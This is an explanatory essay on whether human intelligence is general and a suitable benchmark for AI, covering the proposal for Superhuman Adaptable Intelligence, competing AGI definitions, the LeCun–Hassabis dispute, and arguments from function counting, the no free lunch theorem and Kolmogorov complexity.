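# Are Humans a Good Benchmark of General Intelligence? What It Would Mean to Exceed Humans at Anything Important

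## What is the dispute about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI with broad rather than narrow ability. Most definitions count a system as AGI when it can match people across most kinds of mental work. In February 2026 four researchers proposed that the field give up this goal and aim instead for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). One of them is Yann LeCun of New York University, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), argues that people are specialised animals, good at the tasks their survival depended on and poor at most others, so a machine that matched them would still not be general.

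### The wording of the proposal

Goldfeder and colleagues define SAI more than once, and the definitions do not match. In their abstract, an SAI system can learn to beat people at "anything important that we can do" and can also fill the gaps where humans have no skill. In their formal definition, SAI can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to tasks "that have utility" outside the human domain (the set of tasks people can do).

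The abstract limits the human tasks to important ones. The formal definition includes human tasks whether or not they are important, but puts a similar limit on tasks beyond human reach. For example, people can clip a hedge into the shape of a peacock, though few would call this important. A system that could never learn to do it better than a gardener might still be SAI under the abstract, but it would fail the formal definition. The paper's closing discussion gives a third version, in which SAI adapts rapidly to "*important* tasks inside and outside the human domain". This version limits both kinds of task to important ones and no longer requires SAI to exceed humans.

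The abstract's restriction to human tasks fits the rest of their case better. They argue that resources are finite and should go to useful tasks, which gives no reason to spend any on hedges. They also write that SAI need not have mastered the whole human domain. The formal definition is compatible with that remark only because it concerns learning: a system must be able to learn to beat people at any one human task, but it need not hold all those skills at once. For the same reason, they propose to measure SAI by adaptation speed, or how quickly a system learns a new task.

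### Where the terms came from

The term AGI has two separate origins. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a conference paper about future arms races, used it for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud was thinking of machines that could replace people in tasks from managing a mine to planning a battle, and he added that they need not be conscious or resemble a brain.

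The term spread from a different source. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book and wanted a less provocative title than their provisional one, "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for suggestions, and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, came up with Artificial General Intelligence. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, puts the date at 2001. It quotes the book's description of AGI, which covers systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve new ones that "they didn't know about at the time of their creation".

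The human standard is central to Gubrud's definition, but the definition in the book that gave the field its name does not mention people, so the term's origins do not oblige anyone to measure AGI against humans. The book's editor, Goertzel, did not expect complete generality either. He calls the word "general" problematic because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, though some systems can still be more general than others.

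"Human-level" is often a less exact term than "AGI", though it sounds more exact. It has a meaning only when the speaker states which people, at which task, and under which conditions. Researchers choose different people for the comparison. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a "well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Many AI studies use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). A machine could therefore count as human-level in one study and fall short in another with the same score.

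The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology.

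People often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the US Marine Corps University, gives a definition much like Bostrom's and applies it to both. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that many people who now talk of AGI mean superintelligence. But the breadth of a system's abilities is different from their level. A pocket calculator exceeds humans only at arithmetic, while the first large language models had broad abilities but were barely articulate. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra, and whether that is true depends heavily on what one means by "AGI".

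### Four jobs for the human comparison

Most of these definitions refer to humans, but for different purposes. Humans can serve as proof that general intelligence is possible, a threshold for a machine to cross, a unit for measuring it, or a ceiling on what it could or should become. Much of the argument about AGI comes from people with one of these purposes in mind answering people with another.

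Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses two of them in a single reply in an interview transcribed by Versolexis. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, because the brain is "the only existence proof we have" of general intelligence and therefore "the bar for what AGI should be". That conclusion needs a further step. Birds prove that heavier-than-air flight is possible, but it doesn't follow that an aeroplane should have to do everything a bird can. Hendrycks and colleagues reason the same way when they turn to humans as "the only existing example of general intelligence" and then build their test from the abilities that psychologists measure in people.

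Using humans as a unit of measurement requires a more elaborate method. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving an AI system and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculating the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. An earlier scale from Google DeepMind, the Levels of AGI, is similar. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises it as starting with systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human and ending with systems that outperform all humans.

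On a scale of this kind, two systems that both beat everyone in the sample get the same percentile, however far apart they are. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, saw this difficulty in IQ scores, which place a person relative to a group. They wrote that some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, so they looked for an absolute measure instead.

Hardly anyone argues that human intelligence is a ceiling. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. Gubrud thought in 1997 that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, because a machine does not tire and its owner can copy it without twenty years of schooling. The design of a test can still impose a ceiling. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that can "match or exceed" an educated adult, but their scale stops at 100%, which is AGI, so a system far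 beyond any adult could score no higher. They gave GPT-4 (2023) 27% and GPT-5 (2025) 57%.

A person can accept one of these jobs and reject another without contradiction. Genewein and colleagues accept humans as a threshold, since they define AGI as beginning at roughly the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. They reject humans as a ceiling because they think it unlikely that AI will stop at or near human intelligence. They also don't use humans as the basic unit. Their underlying scale is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which measures how well an agent achieves its goals across all computable environments. Legg co-wrote both the Genewein paper and the Burnell paper, which scores machines in human percentiles. The two measures are compatible because laboratories can measure percentiles this year, while the universal scale is a theoretical guide to higher levels of intelligence.

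Goldfeder and colleagues oppose treating human performance as a ceiling, but they keep it as a threshold. They think benchmarks tied to human scores lead research towards the wrong target, although they allow that human performance can be a useful reference early in development. They still need the threshold because their goal has "superhuman" in its name, and judging whether a system has exceeded humans at a task requires knowing how well humans do it.

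### A map of the definitions

To compare AGI with its rivals, Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions along two axes. One separates AI that can do tasks as it stands from AI that can learn to do them. The other is the scope of the tasks, for which they list four options:

- anything
- anything important
- anything humans can do
- anything humans can do that is important.

OpenAI's definition is probably the best known. Its charter, which heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This defines AGI by what systems do and compares them with humans only on important tasks, using economic value to judge importance.

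Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, belongs on the learning side. He treats skill as only the output of intelligence, which he defines as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains relative to its built-in knowledge and experience. By this measure, a program that plays a game superbly after unlimited practice may show very little intelligence. Chollet also holds that human intelligence should be the benchmark for general AI, so his scope is what humans can do.

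Legg and Hutter's definition has the widest scope, covering every environment that a computer could simulate. Goldfeder and colleagues read it as concerned with ability rather than adaptability, which would put it among the definitions based on what a system can do.

That last placement is open to question. An agent in Legg and Hutter's scheme does not know which environment it is in, so it has to learn in order to score well, and Genewein and colleagues describe the ideal agent under this measure as a learning algorithm. Hassabis is also hard to place. His requirement that a system have all the capabilities of the human mind sounds like a demand for performance, yet he told Big Technology, "When we say general, we mean general learning." A long enough list of human abilities will include the ability to learn, as the list by Hendrycks and colleagues does. The distinction between doing and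 learning is therefore more often one of emphasis than of kind. It matters most in testing, where an examiner has to decide whether to score what a system can do today or how fast it improves.

SAI is clearly on the learning side, but its scope depends on which definition is used. Goldfeder and colleagues classify its scope as "anything important", inside and outside the human realm, and the version in their closing discussion fits that description. Their formal definition fits none of the four options, because it covers every human task, important or not, and the useful tasks that humans cannot do.

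### Three questions

The dispute comes down to three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

LeCun and Hassabis disagreed publicly in December 2025 about whether human intelligence is general. The question is difficult partly because "general" can mean able to learn anything in principle, or good at a wide range of things in practice.

The dispute is about whether human intelligence is general and whether it is a useful measure for machines. Goldfeder and colleagues answer no to both questions, and they find rival definitions infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess. Chollet regards human intelligence as general only in a limited sense, but he still wants to test machines against it.

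Someone who gives up on AGI as a goal could instead aim for universal intelligence, economic value, a list of particular problems worth solving, or SAI. Anyone who chooses SAI has to say which tasks are important, which useful tasks are beyond human ability, and how people could judge a machine's work on those tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and societal agreement as possible tests of importance, but leave the choice to others.

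## Is human intelligence general or specialised?

### The exchange of December 2025

LeCun had objected to the word "general" well before the argument became public. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, part of which appears in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized" and that AGI is therefore a misnomer. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*, a podcast episode released on 15 December 2025, he said that general intelligence does not exist, since people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion."

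Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains are "extremely general". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but claimed that a system like the brain can, in theory, learn anything a computer could compute, given enough time, memory and data.

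On 22 December, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Google DeepMind, posted "Demis is right", as Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reported. He gave no argument of his own.

LeCun answered Hassabis that their disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He makes the same point in an interview, LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). He says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but "It's the word general that I just don't agree with."

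The paper he co-wrote in February 2026 goes further, making a claim about people as well as terminology. Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two terms and say that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a universal computer, which they doubt, they argue that people have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". The first of the paper's five positions is that human intelligence is not general "in any meaningful way".

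### The case for specialisation

People who call humans general may mean that an educated adult can do a wide range of things, or that humans can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both claims are circular, because the people who make them define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans are general.

They answer the first claim by saying that an average adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. This is weak because grandmasters and Beethoven are human too, so it shows only that people differ from one another. Their better evidence is about what even the most gifted and best-trained people cannot do.

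Some of the evidence that human intelligence is specialised comes from Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Computers have had great difficulty with tasks that people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, but much less with tasks that people find hard, such as chess and calculus. LeCun said on the podcast that robots still could not do what any cat can. The usual explanation is that natural selection refined movement and vision over hundreds of millions of years but never selected for skill at calculus. The effort a person feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a task needs. A mind equally suited to every task would find tasks that need less computation easier, but human minds often don't.

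LeCun gives everyday examples in the interview with Manyika. People once made careers out of calculating tables of logarithms, which computers now do far better. He recalls that in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, asking a robot to solve an integral was a way to test its intelligence. Ordinary software can now do that. A $30 gadget can beat most people at chess.

He attributes the chess result to memory and speed. A player who looks ahead has to consider each possible move, each reply to it, and so on. If every position allows 30 moves, there are 900 ways to play the next two moves and 810,000 ways to play the next four. A computer can store and compare far more of these positions than a person, who can keep only a few in mind at once.

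Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards. Writing a program that plays far better than Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult, so in their view his reputation reflects how badly other people play.

This argument conflates capability, which is how difficult a task an agent can manage, with generality, which is how evenly it succeeds across all tasks up to a given difficulty. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) measured the two separately in humans, other animals and AI systems, and found that an individual can have one without the other.

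If the complaint about Carlsen is only that machines play chess better, it concerns his capability, not his generality. But Goldfeder and colleagues also say that superhuman chess takes little computation. If so, Carlsen is another example of Moravec's paradox, because people fail at a task that takes little computation while managing others that take much more, such as seeing. This unevenness does count against their generality.

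Goldfeder and colleagues also suggest that people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. This may explain the feeling, but it's poor evidence that the blind spots are large. People discovered every weakness on LeCun's list and then built machines to compensate for it.

### The case for generality

Hassabis agrees that Carlsen's play is not perfect, since Carlsen has a finite memory and limited time for each move. But Hassabis is impressed that humans, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, could invent chess at all, along with "all the other aspects of modern civilization from science to 747s".

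Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a similar case eight years earlier in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had written that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus and a human's in being human. Yudkowsky answered that being human is a much broader problem, "which is why we can walk on the Moon and the octopus can't". People also learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, neither of which existed while the human brain was evolving.

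He does not think that people are completely general. To show that generality comes in degrees, he compares four ways of predicting a series of coin flips:

- A fixed rule always gives heads a 73% chance. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias, and it cannot adjust to any other.
- Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias from experience. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). It soon does nearly as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it can also learn other biases.
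- A person can notice order as well as frequency. If the flips repeat heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule will settle on a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person will soon predict every flip.
- Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that no real computer could carry out, would learn any sequence that a short enough program can generate.

Each method handles a wider range of sequences than the one before. People come third, well above a fixed rule but well short of the theoretical limit.

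Chollet had asked whether a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body would ever learn to use eight arms. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows. In terms of the same coins, the motor cortex, which controls movement, might resemble the fixed rule and be unable to learn to control any other kind of body. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also starts at 73% but can change. After a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its estimate would be down to about 13% and still falling.

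Calling human intelligence "specialised" could mean that people have an inborn head start at some tasks or that they have inborn limits on what they can learn. Only the second would prevent them from learning many other tasks. Moravec's paradox is good evidence that people have head starts in vision and movement, but it does not show that they have limits elsewhere, since people do learn calculus, although slowly.

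The 747 is stronger evidence about people collectively than about individual brains. No one has ever built an airliner alone, and the engineers who built the 747 relied on centuries of mathematics and metalworking. Yudkowsky himself doubts that even the most talented person, working out how to play Go without teachers or records, could beat a professional of the lowest rank. But he argues that civilisation had no outside teacher either, so people must have worked everything out between them. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, likewise places people with computers, and people in organisations, closer to general intelligence than individuals are, though with blind spots of their own. The case for generality is therefore stronger for many people working over many generations than for one person in one lifetime.

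### Does Turing completeness make people general?

Hassabis also makes a theoretical argument, based on an idea from the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary computer that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols, one at a time, on an endless tape. He showed that one such machine can carry out any computation that any other can, if its tape also contains the right program. Computer scientists call a system Turing-complete if it can do the same.

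A person with a pen and unlimited paper passes this test. They read a symbol, look up the rule, write the next symbol and repeat. With enough patience, they could run any program. A brain without paper has a finite memory and can only approximate this, which is why Hassabis calls brains "approximate Turing Machines".

However, even a cheap home computer would be Turing complete if someone kept adding memory, and few people would call it generally intelligent. Turing completeness therefore cannot be what makes people more general than a home computer.

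Running a program is also different from learning. Someone who learns a task has to find a method that works, from examples or practice, whereas someone who runs a program by hand only has to follow instructions that somebody else has worked out. Hassabis says that a general system can *learn* anything computable, which is a bigger claim than that it can compute anything computable. A person could run a learning program by hand, but the finished method would then be on the paper, and the person might not understand any of it.

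Time is another obstacle. A laptop can perform a billion simple steps in about a second. A person doing one step per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years. Someone working through a chess program by hand could spend a whole career on a move that the laptop chooses in a second. In theory this person could play as well as the program, but they would never finish a game.

Some computable problems are beyond any physical system. In *General intelligence*, an article for the online encyclopaedia Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the example of a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that a computer can easily calculate from a piece of text. Recovering a long random text from its fingerprint is computable, because a program could try every possible text until one matched. Any Turing-complete system could therefore do it with unlimited time and memory, but if the hash is secure, no mind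 or machine that fits inside the universe could finish the search.

Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that the theoretical argument shows little about what people can do in practice, but their reply doesn't refute Hassabis. They take him to mean that people could adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources, and they object that people don't have enough. He had already accepted that finite systems specialise. Their "tiny sliver" measures people against every possible problem, as does LeCun's count of how few Boolean (yes-or-no) functions a brain could compute. Any machine that anyone could build would also handle only a sliver of those problems.

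### Evidence from psychology

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in another sense, to mean a common factor behind people's results on different mental tests, which they call *g*. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one test tended to do well on the others. In the figures Yudkowsky cites, students' marks in French and English had a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is the maximum. A single score that Spearman derived from all the tests had a correlation of 0.88 with the French marks.

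*g* describes how people differ on tests that people are able to take. It doesn't cover tasks that nobody can do, so it doesn't prove that humans are general. The LessWrong essay calls the name a misnomer for this reason. Yudkowsky compares *g* to a "Fly-Q" score that ranks pigeons by flying skill. The score would not help much in building the first flying machine, because the builder would need to know how birds stay in the air at all. He still counts *g* as some evidence of generality, because IQ would probably not exist if people had no general ability of any kind.

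Other research seems to favour specialisation. Many evolutionary psychologists describe the mind as a set of modules that each deal quickly and automatically with one kind of problem, such as recognising faces. If each module evolved for a particular purpose, a mind made only of modules would be a collection of specialised abilities.

*The evolution of general intelligence*, a review of research on humans and other animals, allows for both general and specialised intelligence. It proposes that modular abilities can arise in two ways. Some develop automatically and have fixed content. Others are learned and become automatic with practice, so their content can vary. Reading is an example of the second kind. Literate adults can hardly look at a word without reading it, but writing is only about five thousand years old, which is too recent for a reading module to have evolved. So the speed and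 ease of a skill do not prove that people evolved to have it.

The same review finds that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence in those animals too, but it calls for more tests of whether the statistical factor reflects general intelligence, particularly in primates. If mice have something like *g*, *g* alone cannot explain why people, unlike mice, build airliners. The review gives more weight to social learning, and finds support for the view that young animals depend on others to develop the skills they need to survive. This fits the earlier point that human achievements are products of cultures more than of individual brains.

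Yudkowsky thinks a comparison between species is much better evidence than *g*. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet people can learn a huge variety of things for which they have no instinct. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb inside it. He infers that very different tasks must require much of the same mental work, since otherwise people would have no reason to be better than chimpanzees at so many of them. He describes human intelligence as "significantly more generally applicable" than that of chimpanzees, but not perfectly general. People find walking easier to learn than calculus, and they write computer programs with brain areas that evolved for seeing and hearing, which he considers one reason they are so bad at it.

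Goldfeder and colleagues could accept nearly all of this, since they say that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things".

### Which parts are verbal and which are factual

Whether to call this wide but uneven ability "general" is a question about words. A 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, calls humans "paradigm examples of general intelligence". This use defines the term by reference to people, much as the metre was once defined by a metal bar in Paris, so calling humans general is true but uninformative. LeCun wants the word to mean "without restriction", and in that sense humans are not general and no physical system could be. No experiment can settle which meaning to use. LeCun's objection in the interview is largely about the word, since he still expects machines to match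 people in every domain.

The comparative claims are factual, and hardly anyone disputes that people can learn a wider range of tasks than chimpanzees or octopuses. It is harder to say how much wider. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that there is no mature formal theory of generality and that it cannot quantify the range of environments in which a mind copes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues offer a number, but it depends on which tasks the tester includes and how their difficulty is measured.

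The most important factual question is how far human learning reaches beyond the tasks that evolution selected for. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address" but cannot reach a high level at many tasks outside it. Testing this claim requires saying in advance where the range ends. Driving a car is new, but it draws on old skills such as judging distance and steering around obstacles, so it could count as inside. Quantum mechanics is harder to place. If a task counts as inside the range just because people learn it well, no result could contradict the claim.

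A fair test would use pairs of tasks that need similar amounts of computation, where only one task in each pair resembles something our ancestors did. Researchers could then measure how long people take to learn each task and how good they eventually become. They could test the octopus question in roughly this way by having volunteers learn to control either a two-armed or an eight-armed robot from a console. If the eight-armed group were slow at first but caught up, that would suggest people have a head start with familiar bodies. If that group stopped improving at a much lower level however long they practised, that would be evidence of a real limit and would support Goldfeder and colleagues.

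## Does mathematics show that no intelligence can be general?

Two arguments against the possibility of general intelligence are mathematically sound, but they give the same weight to every possible problem, nearly all of which nobody will ever meet. LeCun counts all the tasks that could exist and finds that a brain could do almost none of them. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no free lunch theorem, by which all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible problem.

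### Counting every possible task

A Boolean function is a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer to every possible input. Two light switches, for example, have four possible settings, and a rule must answer yes or no for each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 different rules. One is "yes if both switches are on" and another is "always no". Three switches have eight settings, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. With n switches there are 2^(2^n) rules. Five switches give more than four billion, and ten give a number with 309 digits.

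LeCun applies this to eyesight in the AI Podcast interview *Yann LeCun*. He treats the million or so fibres of one optic nerve as switches that are either on or off. Recognising a pattern such as a face, on this model, is a Boolean function of a million inputs. He says there are 2^1,000,000 such functions, but that is the number of possible input patterns. The number of functions is 2^(2^1,000,000). Nobody could write this number out in full, because even its digit count has more than 300,000 digits.

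In his exchange with Hassabis, LeCun compared this total with the capacity of a brain. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If 32 bits are enough to describe the strength of each synapse, then 3.2 × 10^15 bits describe them all, and the brain can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) states. In each state, the brain can compute only one function of the optic nerve's signals, so it can compute at most that many functions.

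That is enough to cover every function of 51 inputs, but not every function of 52, because each extra input doubles the number of answers to store. With a million inputs, the share of functions a brain can cover is practically zero. It would still be vanishingly small if the brain had to be right about only 99% of the patterns. LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized".

### The same count for a computer

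Any machine would do just as badly. *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that all the matter in the universe can register about 10^90 bits. A computer using all of them as memory could store any function of 298 binary inputs, but not every function of 299. An 18-by-18-pixel black-and-white picture has 324 inputs, one for each pixel.

LeCun could accept this, since he doesn't think machines can be general either. But a test that every possible system fails cannot show that people are unusually narrow.

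Almost all the functions in the count are also not tasks in any ordinary sense. "Is there a face in this picture?" is a short question because pictures with faces have something in common. A typical function has no such common feature, as if someone had tossed a coin for each of the 2^1,000,000 patterns, so the only way to state the task would be to list every result. The list would not fit in the universe, so nobody could set the task or mark the answers.

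If we count only the tasks that someone could state on one page, the brain has enough possible states, on LeCun's figures, to have a separate one for each task. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits per character, holds 24,000 bits, so one page can state at most 2^24,000 different tasks, and the brain has far more possible states than that. The count therefore gives no reason to think that people couldn't learn all of these tasks, though it doesn't prove that they could. Some tasks are short to state but impossible to do, such as recovering a long random text from its cryptographic hash.

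LeCun has a better argument in the same interview. He imagines cutting someone's optic nerve and inserting a device that reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive the same information. He thinks even an infant with this device would never learn to see as well as other people, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in the world would reach neurons that are far apart. A program that started with no assumptions about which pixels are neighbours would learn equally well whether or not its pixels were scrambled in this way.

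If LeCun is right about the infant, people would be bad at this task because of how their brains are built, and some machines would not be bad at it. That would be evidence of specialisation, but it depends on what he knows about the wiring of the cortex and would be just as strong without the count.

### The no free lunch theorem

The no free lunch theorem concerns learning rather than storage. A small example is enough to show how it works.

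Suppose a warehouse trainee is trying to work out which parcels the manager rejects. Each parcel is heavy or light, large or small, and domestic or foreign, which makes eight kinds. The trainee has seen the manager's decisions on six kinds, and the manager rejected every heavy parcel and accepted every light one. The two kinds the trainee has not yet seen are heavy small foreign parcels and light small foreign parcels.

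The manager could have any of four rules for these two kinds of parcel, and all four fit what the trainee has seen. A sensible trainee expects the pattern to continue and predicts that the manager will reject the heavy parcel and accept the light one. A contrary trainee predicts the opposite.

| Manager's decision on the two unseen kinds | Sensible trainee's correct predictions | Contrary trainee's correct predictions |
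|---|---|---|
| Reject both | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Reject only the heavy one | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Reject only the light one | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Accept both | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

No other way of learning does better. Each unseen parcel is rejected in two of the four possibilities and accepted in the other two, so any prediction is right half the time.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the same thing for any number of inputs and answers. In its example, an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. A learner sees that the rule leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, and has to predict what it turns 0 into. About 288 quintillion rules fit these three examples. Most people would guess 0, but each of the 19 possible answers is correct under an equal share of those rules.

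Researchers often choose between learning methods by testing each one on data it did not train on and keeping the best. David Wolpert, who proved the first of the No Free Lunch theorems in the 1990s, explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that they imply keeping the worst would give the better result just as often over all possible problems.

He writes that nobody should read the theorems as support for the view that all problems are equally likely. He uses the equal average to show that a method's success depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on. The sensible trainee does better than the contrary one in any warehouse where managers tend to follow simple rules.

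The equal average is a demanding condition. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint study the theorem for optimisation, the search for the best of many options. For a set of equally likely problems, the theorem holds only if shuffling the scores among the options always gives another problem in the set. If the problem is to find the highest point on a map, for example, shuffling the heights would turn the Alps into a field of spikes unlike any place on Earth, so real landscapes do not meet the condition. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the kinds of problem people deal with in practice are unlikely to meet it either.

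Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to reject any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. They say it shows that no single algorithm "works best for every problem". That is true, but a general system does not have to be the best at everything. A decathlete can be very good at ten events even though a specialist would win each of them.

The theorem applies to their proposal too. Over all possible problems, an SAI system would average 50% on unseen yes-or-no cases. They accept that an adaptable system needs strong assumptions about the world, and the designer of a general system can make the same assumptions. As AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety, puts it, AGI "is only required to perform well in one universe - ours".

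### Why real problems are easier than random ones

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) give the fullest reply to the no free lunch argument in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They argue that real data contain simple patterns, that neural networks are biased toward them, and that one kind of learner can therefore succeed at many unrelated problems.

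They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data in a fixed programming language. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them can be much shorter than the list itself.

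Compressible data are rare. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n − k + 1) programs at least k bits shorter than that, and each program produces only one string. The probability that a random string compresses by k bits or more is therefore at most 2^(1 − k). For 10 bits, that is 1 in 512. For 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, it is less than 1 in 10^29. So an average over all possible data is almost entirely an average over data with no pattern to learn.

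Goldblum and colleagues turn this into a no free lunch theorem of their own, Theorem 3.1. Suppose someone labels n examples at random, choosing from C classes. The theorem scores a classifier by its cross-entropy, an average penalty for giving low probabilities to the correct labels. Lower is better, and pure guessing scores ln C. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies:

cross-entropy of p ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c)

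Here K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier, and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language.

The proof treats a classifier as a way to compress the labels. Someone could send the classifier and a shorter list of corrections instead of the full list of labels. Random labels almost never compress, so the classifier must be at least about as long as the space it saves. For example, if there are 100 million random labels from two classes and the classifier's shortest program is a million bits long, the classifier cannot score better than about 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. A much longer program could do better, but only by storing the labels.

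Real labels can often be compressed a great deal, which is almost never possible with random labels. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on ordinary tables of data and on two standard collections of labelled photographs, then used the networks to compress the labels. For the photographs and most of the tables, the result was much shorter than a plain list of the labels. For the photographs, it was still much shorter after they added the size of the network and the decoding program.

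### Do neural networks prefer simple patterns?

A learner can benefit from simple patterns only if it tends to find them. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs and built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They turned each column of tables on subjects such as airline delays into a pixel and trained the networks on the resulting pictures. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no special connection, but the networks still predicted new cases well.

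The researchers could explain nearly all of this success by simplicity. They used a formula that limits how much worse a model can do on new cases than on its training examples:

extra error ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

K is the length of the model's compressed program in bits, and n is the number of training examples. With a 10,000-bit program and a million examples, the extra error is less than 6 percentage points with 99% confidence. The formula's limits for the image networks were close to the errors the researchers measured.

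This experiment is relevant to LeCun's example of the scrambled optic nerve because he compares the wiring of the visual cortex to a convolutional network. The networks learned despite the wrong wiring, though it may have made them less accurate, which is all LeCun predicts for the infant. The comparison is also limited because a table has far fewer columns than the optic nerve has fibres.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model now mainly of historical interest. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each sequence. This probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complex, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in the largest version than in the smallest.

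GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so the researchers also tested untrained copies of an older model, GPT-2, with random settings. These copies already produced simple repeating sequences of 0s and 1s far more often than coin flips would, and training made the preference stronger.

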